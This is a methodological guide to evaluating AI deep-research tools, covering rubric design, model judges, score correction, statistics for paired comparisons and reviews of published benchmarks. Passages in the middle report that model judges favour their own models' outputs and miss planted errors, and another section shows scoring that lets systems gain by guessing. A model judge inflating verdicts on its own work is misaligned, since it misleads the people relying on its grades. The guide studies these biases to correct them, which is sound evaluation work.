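Each question in *ResearchRubrics* has 20 to 43 criteria, all written by people. The weights run from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 in either direction marks a criterion as mandatory, and smaller weights mark it as optional. Negative criteria describe mistakes, so a report loses points when it meets one. The score is:

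score = Σ*wᵢmᵢ* ÷ the sum of the positive weights

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.

One question asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. Under three of its criteria, a report gains 5 points for covering at least five areas of society, gains 3 for mentioning a law or policy response, and loses 4 for making blanket claims without citations, especially about mental health. Suppose a report covers five areas, mentions no law or policy response, and makes some uncited blanket claims, for which it loses half the penalty points. On these three criteria, it scores 5 − 2 = 3 out of a maximum of 8, or 38%.

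Sharma and colleagues also tried yes-or-no grading, which treats "partly" as "no." This is stricter for positive criteria but more lenient for negative ones. The report on social media would receive no penalty and score 5 ÷ 8, or 63%. A tester who wants yes-or-no grading should therefore word negative criteria so that even one serious instance counts.

These are the overall scores for the 2025 versions of three tools:

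| Deep-research tool | With partial credit | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

All three tools did worst on points that a well-informed reader would expect without asking for them, and on connecting information from different sources.

Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three model judges with those of nine human annotators on 303 responses. Agreement, measured as macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was also allowed. Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to check, although part of the gap is unavoidable because three possible verdicts leave more room for disagreement than two.

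The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples in parentheses raised yes-or-no agreement by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, which is a good reason not to let a model polish a finished rubric.

In an earlier version of the paper, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's tools tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Longer reports may contain more of what the rubric asks for, or the judges may favor length even when they grade one criterion at a time. A tester could check whether judges favor length by padding some reports with repetition and seeing if their scores rise.

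The people who wrote these rubrics had strong science and engineering backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in each question. Someone writing a social-science rubric needs to know which studies matter and what their designs can establish.

### A rubric for the question on cash transfers

The reference answer on cash transfers and child stunting can be turned into criteria almost directly. The weights below are one reasonable choice:

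| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Concludes that cash transfer programs probably reduce stunting on average | +5 |
| Gives an average reduction of 1 to 2.2 percentage points, or the equivalent in another unit | +4 |
| Says that the evidence for unconditional cash alone doesn't rule out zero effect | +3 |
| Says that results vary widely between programs (e.g., from a drop of 10 points to a rise of 11) | +2 |
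| Says that the review did not directly test the difference between South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa | +2 |
| Says that studies have shown cash to have no effect on stunting | −5 |
| Says that a program feature causes larger reductions, based only on a comparison between programs (e.g., "attaching conditions makes cash more effective") | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 16. Invented report A, which mentions only the uncertainty about unconditional cash and one unfavorable estimate, earns 3 points, or 19%. Invented report B earns every positive point except the 4 for the size of the effect, for a total of 12 points, or 75%.

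Report B gets zero for its wrong number, the same as if it had left the number out. A wrong number can do more harm, so the tester could subtract 2 points for an average outside the accepted range, which would lower Report B's score to 63%. The tester should also recalculate the scores with equal weights. If the ranking of the systems changes, the result depends on a judgment about importance that readers may not share.

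Each criterion should ask for one thing. If a criterion reads "Gives the size of the effect and explains how it varies", a grader has to guess how to score a report that does only one of the two. Each criterion should also include the expected answer, so that a judge doesn't accept a wrong figure such as 3.15 points.

### Penalties for unsupported causal language

Whether a causal statement deserves a penalty depends on the evidence behind it:

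| Evidence | Acceptable wording | Wording to penalize |
|---|---|---|
| A trial that assigned grants at random | "The grants reduced stunting in this district" | "Grants reduce stunting everywhere" |
| A survey of families with and without grants | "Families with grants had less stunting" | "The grants reduced stunting" |
| A comparison of average effects between programs | "Programs with conditions had larger effects" | "The conditions made the programs more effective" |

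In the survey, better-organized families may be more likely to apply for grants and also feed their children better. In the last row, nobody assigned the conditions at random across programs, which may also differ in country, payment size and health services. This is easy to miss because every program may have had its own randomized trial. A trial that randomly gave some families conditional cash and others unconditional cash would support the causal wording.

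Some studies without random assignment also justify causal language. For example, a program may admit families below an income limit, and economists can compare those just below it with those just above. The coders should decide before the test which studies support causal claims and list them in the rubric, because the sentence "grants reduced stunting" alone doesn't give a model judge enough information to identify the kind of study behind it.

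If the rubric contained only penalties, a tool could avoid them by calling every result an association. The first criterion on stunting prevents this by giving its 5 points only to reports that conclude the programs *reduce* stunting. The tester also has to decide how often a penalty can apply. A long report has more chances to overstate something, so one option is to apply the full penalty once if the mistake affects the summary or conclusion, and half the penalty if it appears only in the body.

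### Expert guidance and uncited claims in DEER

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 rubric items for all 50 of its tasks. This makes scores easier to compare across questions, but a general item about sound analysis doesn't specify which mistakes a judge should look for. An expert in the relevant field therefore also wrote guidance for each task, with checkable statements of what a good report should contain.

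Han and colleagues tested the method on 45 reports, each graded by two experts in its subject. They added one aid at a time and averaged the results over five model judges:

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Agreement on which report is better |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 0.64 | 66% |
| General headings | 0.67 | 80% |
| Headings and detailed items | 0.62 | 78% |
| Headings, items and expert guidance | 0.75 | 84% |
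| *Two experts compared with each other* | *0.81* | *79%* |

The detailed items helped only when the judges also had the expert guidance. A tester with little time should use it to specify what a correct answer to each question contains rather than to lengthen a list of general qualities.

DEER also checks claims against their sources, including many claims that have no citation of their own. For example, a report might cite a trial for a six-point rise in school attendance and later say, without a citation, that attendance improved more than test scores. A language model identifies the earlier sentences that this claim depends on, and DEER checks the claim against the sources those sentences cite. DEER does not check claims with no related citation, so testers need to count them and verify a sample by hand.

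Systems that scored higher on quality often scored lower on evidence. GPT-5 without web search scored 5.57 out of 10 for fulfilling the request and 2.11 for the integrity of its information, while OpenAI's deep-research tool scored 4.67 and 7.14. Averaging the two kinds of score would hide this difference. Wu similarly found that general rubric scores could miss factual failures. The whole procedure cost about $0.50 to $1.00 per report, so 300 reports would cost $150 to $300, not counting the experts' time.

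### Judges that search for themselves

A judge without web access has to rely on the rubric, the report and its own training. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge should have the same capabilities as the research agent, including search. Their system first researches the question and writes a checklist of current facts. It also plans how to test the report's reasoning, then looks for outside evidence on the report's claims.

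DREAM was compared with the two scoring methods from DeepResearch Bench, RACE, which scores report quality, and FACT, which checks citations. The first test used reports on 20 fast-changing subjects, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, written with information up to three different dates. DREAM's coverage score was 79 for reports with information up to December 2025, 45 for those up to January 2025 and 22 for those up to January 2024. RACE gave the December 2025 and January 2025 reports practically the same comprehensiveness score.

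The second test added circular arguments and unsupported conclusions to fluent reports on ten questions. DREAM's reasoning score fell by about 40% on average and RACE's by 9%, and RACE scored some of the flawed reports higher than the sound ones. The third test replaced true claims with false ones that had matching citations, so FACT's score stayed the same no matter how many claims were false, while DREAM's factuality score fell as that number rose.

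The tests were small, and Ben Avraham and colleagues designed them around weaknesses that DREAM was built to fix. The tests still show that a judge with search can catch outdated working papers and false claims that are accurately cited. But such a judge can also repeat the research agent's mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that DeepFact-Eval, which also searches the literature, sometimes missed important evidence, misread a study that closely matched the claim, or overlooked a small claim inside a long sentence.

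In a comparison of research systems, a model judge that can search for studies is most useful for checking claims that the reference answer doesn't cover. It shouldn't replace the reference answer, because it may find different studies when grading two reports on the same question. It also costs more than a judge without search and may use studies published after the question's cut-off date.

### Planted errors that judges miss

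Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on errors planted in known locations. They had a language model add one specific error to one passage of either a record of an agent's research or a finished report. Two people with graduate-level training then confirmed that the new version contained the error and the original didn't. Each judge scored both versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

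| Where the error was | Pairs | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| The agent's use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| The finished report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

A judge failed if it preferred the wrong version or gave both the same score, such as 8 out of 10, so these figures don't mean that the judges did no better than chance. But for someone comparing two systems, a tie is still a missed error. The test included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may do better.

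Judging finished reports in sections raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with a rubric from 33% to 57%, and GPT-5.4's from 38% to 55%. Without a rubric, judging in sections yielded success rates of only 23% and 35%, respectively. Some problems, such as drifting away from the question, were easier to notice in the whole report. A tester can therefore have the judge check individual claims and criteria section by section, and separately review the whole report to decide whether it answers the question.

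Testers can run a small version of this experiment on their own judge. They can take 30 good reports, change one important finding in each (for example, from "no detectable effect" to "no effect"), and count how often the judge changes its verdict on the relevant criterion.

### Judges that favor their own models

A tester who uses an OpenAI model to compare OpenAI's tool with a rival has a possible conflict of interest. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether yes-or-no criteria remove this bias. They started with criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether a text contains a comma. For each combination of judge and writer, they calculated:

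overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge marked as met ÷ all failed criteria

They then divided a judge's rate for its own texts by its average rate for texts from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most judges had ratios above 1, though for the simplest instructions the differences were usually not statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio on programming tasks was 20, but this is based on few errors, since 97% of its verdicts there were right. Most judges showed some self-preference on these tasks too.

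On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while the Llama 4 judges were harsher on their own texts than on others. The bias affected negative criteria more than positive ones, which is a reason to check penalties for causal language especially carefully. The correct verdicts for these conversations came from a vote of five models, not from doctors. In the comma-style tests, a majority vote of judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

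Newer models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, and it persisted with and without a rubric.

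Hiding the product names is therefore not enough. Ansari and colleagues even found that revealing them slightly reduced the bias. But they compared the judges with one another, not with physicians, so the study can't show which judge was right about a given answer. A model may also overrate its own answer because it repeats the same mistake when grading.

The best protection against a judge favoring its own company's models is to use a judge from a company whose models none of the tested systems use. This may be impossible in a test of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic products, and a purpose-built agent may run on one of their models too. In that case, the tester can use judges from several companies and publish each judge's scores separately. If the ranking changes with the judge, people have to decide which ranking is right.

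### Validating the judge and correcting its scores

Before anyone grades a report, the tester should remove product names, put all citations in one format and shuffle the reports. The tester should keep headings and tables that help readers understand the content. Hwang and colleagues converted all reports to one format, which they suspect is part of why the experts ranked Elicit's reports lower than the model judge did. The tester can also check whether the blinding has failed by asking graders to guess which product wrote each report and seeing if they are usually right.

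People then grade a random sample of criteria from every system, using the same instructions as the model judge and without seeing its verdicts. Two people, preferably specialists, should grade each item and resolve their disagreements. Validating with generalists could make a judge look better than it is. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with experts on 67% of comparisons near their field but only 59% when the experts had written the questions about subjects they knew very well.

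The sample gives two measures for each system. Sensitivity is the share of criteria the report really met that the judge marked as met. Specificity is the share of criteria the report really failed that the judge marked as failed. The overestimation rate that Pombal and colleagues used is 1 minus specificity.

The judge's score contains correct passes and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

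Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In this example, the judge is more lenient toward system A's failures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
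| Corrected rate | 0.40 ÷ 0.55 = 0.73 | 0.58 ÷ 0.75 = 0.77 |

System A scores two points higher than system B before the correction and about four points lower after it. The judge wrongly passed 40% of the criteria that A failed but only 20% of those that B failed. If the tester had used the average specificity of 0.70 for both, the corrected rates would have been 0.77 for A and 0.74 for B, and A would still have ranked first. The sample therefore has to include every system.

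Estimating specificity takes a large sample because only failed criteria count toward it. If system A really fails 27% of its criteria, people have to grade about 185 criteria to find 50 failures. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for a specificity of 0.60 runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, so A's corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78, a range that includes system B's 0.77.

Positive criteria and penalties need separate corrections, because a judge can be good at finding required facts but poor at detecting overstated claims. The correction fails if the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the judge then passes good and bad answers at nearly the same rate. In that case, the tester has to rewrite the criteria or have people do the grading. If the company updates the judge model during the test, the tester should regrade every report with one version or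 repeat the validation for the new version.

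## Deciding whether a difference in scores is real

Even with perfect grading, one system can beat another because the test happened to contain questions that suited it. Another equally good set of questions might have produced a different winner. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted standard statistical methods to this problem, and later papers have extended or disputed parts of its approach.

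Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions users might ask, so the unit of analysis is the question, not the claim. A report with 40 claims is one example of how a tool handles a question, and if the tool's search missed the main trials, many of those claims may be wrong for the same reason. The tester should give each report one score, such as whether its conclusion is right or what share of its claims have support, and then analyze those scores.

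### Comparing answers to the same questions

Suppose a purpose-built agent and a commercial product answer the same 80 questions:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 46 | 14 |
| Agent wrong | 6 | 14 |

The agent gets 60 right (75%) and the product 52 (65%), a difference of 10 points. To calculate the uncertainty, the tester gives each question a 1 if only the agent got it right, a −1 if only the product did, and a 0 otherwise. The variance of these 80 numbers is 0.243, so:

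standard error = √(0.243 ÷ 80) = 0.055

95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.055 = −0.01 to 0.21

The agent could be anywhere from one point worse than the product to 21 points better. The exact McNemar test uses only the 20 questions on which the systems differed. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur 12% of the time (*p* = 0.12), which is above the usual 5% threshold.

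Most of the interval is on the agent's side, so this doesn't mean that the systems are equally good. If every possible split was equally likely before the test, the probability that the agent is better is now about 96%. A ministry that has to pick one of them at the same price should pick the agent, but the evidence is too weak for a builder to announce that the agent has beaten the product.

If the two systems had answered different sets of 80 questions, the interval would have been wider, from −4 to 24 points, because one set might have been harder. Using the same questions removes much of this uncertainty without extra work. The interval formula also works for rubric scores, but McNemar's test works only for answers graded right or wrong.

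In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that Miller's intervals are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst for very small tests and scores near 0% or 100%. If a tool gets 20 out of 20 right, Miller's formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the tool never fails. They recommend Bayesian methods and the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 84% to 100%.

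For the 80 questions above, the choice of method hardly matters. Newcombe's interval for paired results, which builds on Wilson's, also runs from about −1 to 21 points. A tester who reports separate results for 15 education questions should use one of the small-sample methods.

### How many questions the test needs

The required number of questions depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, *δ*. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, Miller's formula gives:

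*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ *δ*² = 7.85 × 0.243 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 190

With 80 questions, the test would detect a true difference of 10 points less than half the time. If each system got its own questions, each would need about 326 to detect that difference reliably. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly four times as many questions.

The tester should choose *δ* before the test, based on what would matter to users. The difference observed in a small pilot is a poor substitute because it may be much too large by chance, but a pilot can supply the variance. If there is no pilot, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the variance of the paired difference is roughly accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For systems that get about 70% right, this is 0.21, which gives 165 questions. The rule may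 underestimate the variance, and therefore the number of questions needed, if the agent and the product succeed on different kinds of questions.

Few tests of research reports are this large. *ResearchRubrics* needed 28 hours per question, and at that rate 190 questions would take more than 5,000 hours. Even very large tests can fail to separate close competitors. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on a leaderboard with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighboring models were too small for the test to detect reliably. Testers can use Miller's sample-size formula as it stands because Miller derived it for paired comparisons, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired.

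### Claims from one report and questions from one source

Suppose the tester checks 40 claims in each of 80 reports from one system. That makes 3,200 claims, but claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together. If *m* is the number of claims per report and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same report, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

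design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8

With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,200 claims provide as much information as about 364 independent ones (3,200 ÷ 8.8). If 90% of the claims are supported, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Ignoring the correlation would give a margin of about one point.

Checking more claims per report soon adds little information. Ten claims from each report make 800 claims, which carry as much information as 286 independent ones, so a quarter of the work yields almost 80% of the information. However many claims the tester checks, these 80 reports can't provide more information than 80 ÷ 0.2 = 400 independent claims would. The tester would do better to spend the time on more questions.

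Questions can also come in groups, as when a tester writes ten from one review of cash transfers. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of grouping with school mathematics problems based on templates. When a test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of scores between tests was 2.7 points. When it had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

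Questions from one review are probably less alike than variants of a mathematics problem. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project, compared with 0.74 among mathematics problems from the same template.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so errors in the same direction accumulate. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the method is reliable only with many groups. Qiu used a similar approach, resampling whole templates, and the intervals for the ten-template tests contained the true score only 85% of the time. Taking two questions from each of 40 reviews is therefore safer than taking 20 from each of four and correcting the result afterward.

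### Repeated runs in the analysis

Because reports vary between runs, the tester may have three scores per question for each system. Miller's method is to average the three and calculate the standard error across the 80 averages. Treating the 240 scores as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow, because each question contributes three of them. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give a formula with this mistake in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, although they warn against it later in the paper.

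With *K* runs of each system, the variance of the paired difference is:

variance = question part + run part ÷ *K*

Suppose that, of the variance of 0.243 in the worked example, 0.100 comes from the questions and 0.143 from differences between runs. Three runs per question would lower the variance to 0.148. If the difference were still 10 points, the interval would run from about 2 to 18 and exclude zero. More runs can't reduce the variance that comes from the questions, so detecting a 10-point difference would take at least 79 questions, however many runs there were.

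Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of runs, using more questions with fewer runs each gives a lower standard error. In their example, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 questions run 4 times each than with 10 questions run 40 times each. Their calculation does not include the cost of writing questions, which is the main expense when each one needs a reference answer.

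Comparing two systems on the same questions cancels out much of the variation in difficulty that affects a single system's score. Wang found that differences between runs are then usually the larger source of noise. On a test of 164 programming problems, averaging many runs lowered the smallest significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Once the questions exist, a few more runs are often the cheapest way to make the comparison more precise. Single runs are risky when differences are small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analyzes 60,000 runs of coding agents, warns that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

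### One main measure and several products

A tester who compares systems on citation accuracy, citation coverage, factual accuracy, recall and the share of correct conclusions has five chances to find a significant difference. If the systems were equally good and the measures independent, tests at the 5% level would find at least one significant difference 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The tester should choose one main measure before running the tests. For most users, that should be the share of overall conclusions that match the reference answer, which the other four measures barely reflect.

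Comparing several products raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. In real data on six small models, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly, but only 3 did after correcting for multiple comparisons.

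Holm's method is one good way to correct for multiple comparisons. Suppose the comparisons between an agent and four products give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The tester compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.004 passes and 0.02 fails, so the agent has beaten only one product, whereas three comparisons would have passed at 0.05 without the correction. Ranking the products against one another as well would raise the total to ten comparisons and make the limits stricter, so the tester has to list the comparisons in the plan in advance.

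The confidence interval for a difference is more informative than whether the difference passed the significance limit, which doesn't show how close the result was. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial products that answer questions from uploaded documents, plus a model without documents. Its limit for six comparisons was 0.0083. The difference between OpenAI's and Google's products had a *p*-value of 0.0084, so it failed, but the evidence is practically the same as if it had passed.

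Evaluators also have to fix the number of questions in advance. Someone who looks at the results after every ten questions and stops once *p* falls below 0.05 will find false differences too often. Some statistical methods allow constant checking, but in Kotawala's data they needed about twice as many questions.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study of engineering problems, is a good example of how to report results. It uses McNemar's exact test, Newcombe's intervals and Holm's correction, and it separates comparisons planned in writing before the main test from those added later.

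### Admissions and serious errors

Answering that the evidence is insufficient earns full credit if the question has no answer. If an answer exists, right-or-wrong scoring gives that response zero, the same as a false answer, so a system can score higher by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose a fix in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs:

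penalty = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is how confident a system should be before it answers. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a system that is 75% sure can expect 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, so it gains only if it is more than 75% sure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) correctly uses a penalty of 3 for 75%, but the preprint incorrectly gives 2.

Suppose the 80 questions all have answers and the results break down like this:

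| | Right | Admission | Minor error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Product | 52 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

A serious error might be reversing the direction of an effect, and a minor one giving a size slightly outside the accepted range. The winner depends on the penalties:

| Scoring rule | Agent | Product |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 52 |
| Minus 1 for any error | 46 | 42 |
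| Minus 1 for a minor error, minus 3 for a serious one | 34 | 38 |
| Minus 3 for any error | 18 | 22 |

The agent is better for someone who will check every answer, but the product may be better for someone who will act on the answers without checking them. The tester has to set the penalties before the test and should publish the counts so that readers can apply their own penalties. The differences between penalized scores also need intervals, which the tester can calculate from the penalized score for each question.

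Penalties change rankings in real tests too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models factual questions without search and subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36%, came first after the penalty because it guessed less often.

The comparison by Do Rosario and colleagues shows how much a detail of the scoring can matter. The uploaded documents lacked the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions, and any answer to these counted as an error, even a true one. The columns without this rule come from the published counts:

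| Product | Accuracy | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1, without the rule | Penalty 4 | Penalty 4, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.862 | 0.872 |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.767 | 0.777 |

Google's product has the highest accuracy. With a penalty of 4, OpenAI's product leads with or without the rule, but with a penalty of 1 its lead depends on the rule. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last in every column.

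A score that penalizes wrong answers can also overrate a system that rarely answers. In the test by Jackson and colleagues, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of questions declined next to accuracy. If a system is right on 85% of the questions it answers, it gets 81% of all questions right when it declines 5% of them, but only 51% when it declines 40%.

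Finally, the tester needs a rule for reports that neither answer the question nor state that the tool couldn't answer it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers a similar case, agents that silently do nothing when they shouldn't act. Giving this silence full credit instead of no credit noticeably changed the ranking of 17 models. A report that does neither should get no credit, even on a question without an answer, because the reader learns nothing from it. Crashes should also score zero, with no penalty, because an empty report can't mislead anyone.

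### What a report of results must state

- The main measure, the planned comparisons, the smallest difference that matters and the date of the written plan
- The number of questions, the number of reviews or studies behind them, and the number of runs per question
- The date and product version for every system
- Each system's score with a 95% interval, before and after any correction for the judge's errors
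- How many questions both systems got right, only one did, and neither did
- The paired difference with its interval, the test used and the exact *p*-value
- How the analysis handled repeated runs and groups of related claims or questions
- The number of comparisons, the correction for them, and which results were exploratory
- Counts of right answers, minor errors, serious errors, admissions, evasive reports and crashes, with the points for each
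- The score of every system on every question and run, in a file that others can reanalyze

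## Judging published comparisons

FutureSearch, Elicit, Perplexity and the OpenScholar team all build research tools, and each has published a comparison of such tools. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their safeguards against bias, though it doesn't make their results wrong. None of the four comparisons focuses on social science.

### FutureSearch's frozen web

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) comes from FutureSearch, a startup that provides AI-based research to clients. It tested 11 commercial web tools and a simple agent run with each of 12 models, counting versions with and without extended thinking separately. A different team made the similarly named DeepResearch Bench.

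The 89 tasks are of eight kinds, including finding a number, tracing a claim to its original source, compiling a dataset, and estimating how likely a claim is to be true. In one task, the agent must find how many Class II recalls of medical devices there have been in the United States. About 40% of the tasks came from work for clients, and FutureSearch invented about 35%. In the other 25%, the agent must reproduce published research, such as data from the research group Epoch AI, while the software blocks the page that contains the answer. Few of the tasks resemble a literature review.

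To build the frozen web, a program ran background searches on each task, used the results to plan more specific searches, and saved the pages it found. Typical collections ranged from about 10,000 pages for claim-checking tasks to 111,000 for evidence-gathering tasks. Bosse and colleagues didn't let a research agent choose the pages, because the collection might then have favored agents that search the same way.

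During the test, each query still goes to Google. The system removes every result it has no stored copy of, has a language model write new snippets for the rest, and returns the list in Google's usual format. The agent then reads the stored pages. The result order comes from the live search, so some newer information can leak in, though Bosse and colleagues assume the effect is minimal.

They also ran the agents on the live web to see how much the freezing mattered. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

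| Model in the simple agent | Live web | Frozen web |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |

On the frozen web, the strong and weak models still scored far apart, but Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to a tie for first. Most scores were lower, possibly because the collection lacked some useful pages. Each agent did each task only twice, so part of the difference is noise. A frozen web like this one can separate good agents from poor ones but can't show which of the top three is best.

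Bosse and colleagues estimate that even a perfect agent would score about 0.8. Some reference answers may be wrong, language models grade some tasks, and other tasks depend on judgment. For example, when an agent estimates the probability of a claim, it scores higher the closer it is to a human analyst's estimate, so it can lose points for being more accurate than the analyst.

By this estimate, o3 on the live web got 64% of what was achievable (0.51 ÷ 0.80). The figure of 0.8 is a rough impression rather than a score that human researchers achieved, and conclusions about progress depend on it. From GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, to o3 a year later, agents closed this much of the gap to the ceiling:

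(0.51 − 0.27) ÷ (0.80 − 0.27) = 45%

With a ceiling of 0.7 the answer would be 56%, and with 0.9 it would be 38%.

### Why ordinary chat beat some deep-research modes

The commercial products couldn't use the frozen web, so people typed the tasks into each product's website and let it search the live internet. They had to exclude tasks that relied on a blocked page, which left 66, and ran each of these once per product.

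ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary search came first, ahead of OpenAI's deep-research tool, which also ran on o3. Perplexity's standard search mode, Perplexity Pro, also beat its deep-research tool. But Google's deep-research tool did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. Claude Research was ahead of ordinary Claude by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

One explanation FutureSearch (2025) offers for ChatGPT's result is that o3 in ordinary chat tended to double-check its findings before answering. Double-checking helps on tasks with one correct answer, where the background material in a long report earns no credit. Bosse and colleagues suspect that people who prefer deep research may value this background more than accuracy when the subject is unfamiliar.

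The procedure may also have lowered the deep-research tools' scores. After each answer, the testers asked the product to convert it to a fixed format for grading. One product found 19 web addresses but included only 17 in the converted version. Google's deep-research tool couldn't produce the format at all, so the testers exported its reports and had Gemini 2.5 Pro convert them. The testers corrected errors by hand where they could. Both Claude products apparently couldn't read PDFs, which was a separate handicap.

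The paper shows the products' scores only in a chart, without confidence intervals, but the likely margin of error is easy to estimate. If two products each get about half of 66 tasks right, the rule of thumb for paired differences gives a variance of about 0.25:

standard error = √(0.25 ÷ 66) = 0.06

A gap of less than about 12 points could therefore be chance, though partial credit on some tasks would lower that threshold somewhat. The test is fair evidence that, in 2025, switching on deep research did not reliably make a product more accurate on short factual questions. It provides little evidence about questions that require weighing 40 studies.

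A reader asked FutureSearch whether the failures were wrong answers or admissions that the tool had found nothing. FutureSearch hadn't counted each kind, but estimated from a look at the records that 70% to 80% of failures on the number-finding tasks were false answers.

FutureSearch uses the benchmark to improve its own research tools, which is a conflict of interest. But its product wasn't in the 2025 comparison, and an OpenAI product won. FutureSearch keeps most of the tasks private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the answers.

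The conflict of interest is stronger in the later results. FutureSearch now runs the benchmark with 169 tasks and newer models in its simple agent. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.553, followed closely by two other Claude models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.540 and o3 scored 0.452. Claude Opus 4.8, though newer than Opus 4.6, scored only 0.502 at its best setting. In a separate article, FutureSearch marks the models that power its own product and points out that they offer some of the best accuracy for their price. A company may reasonably choose its models this way, but it then has a commercial interest in the ranking.

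These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because FutureSearch has changed both the tasks and the agent. The June table also contains no commercial deep-research tools, so it can't show whether ordinary chat still beats them.

### Elicit's panel of researchers

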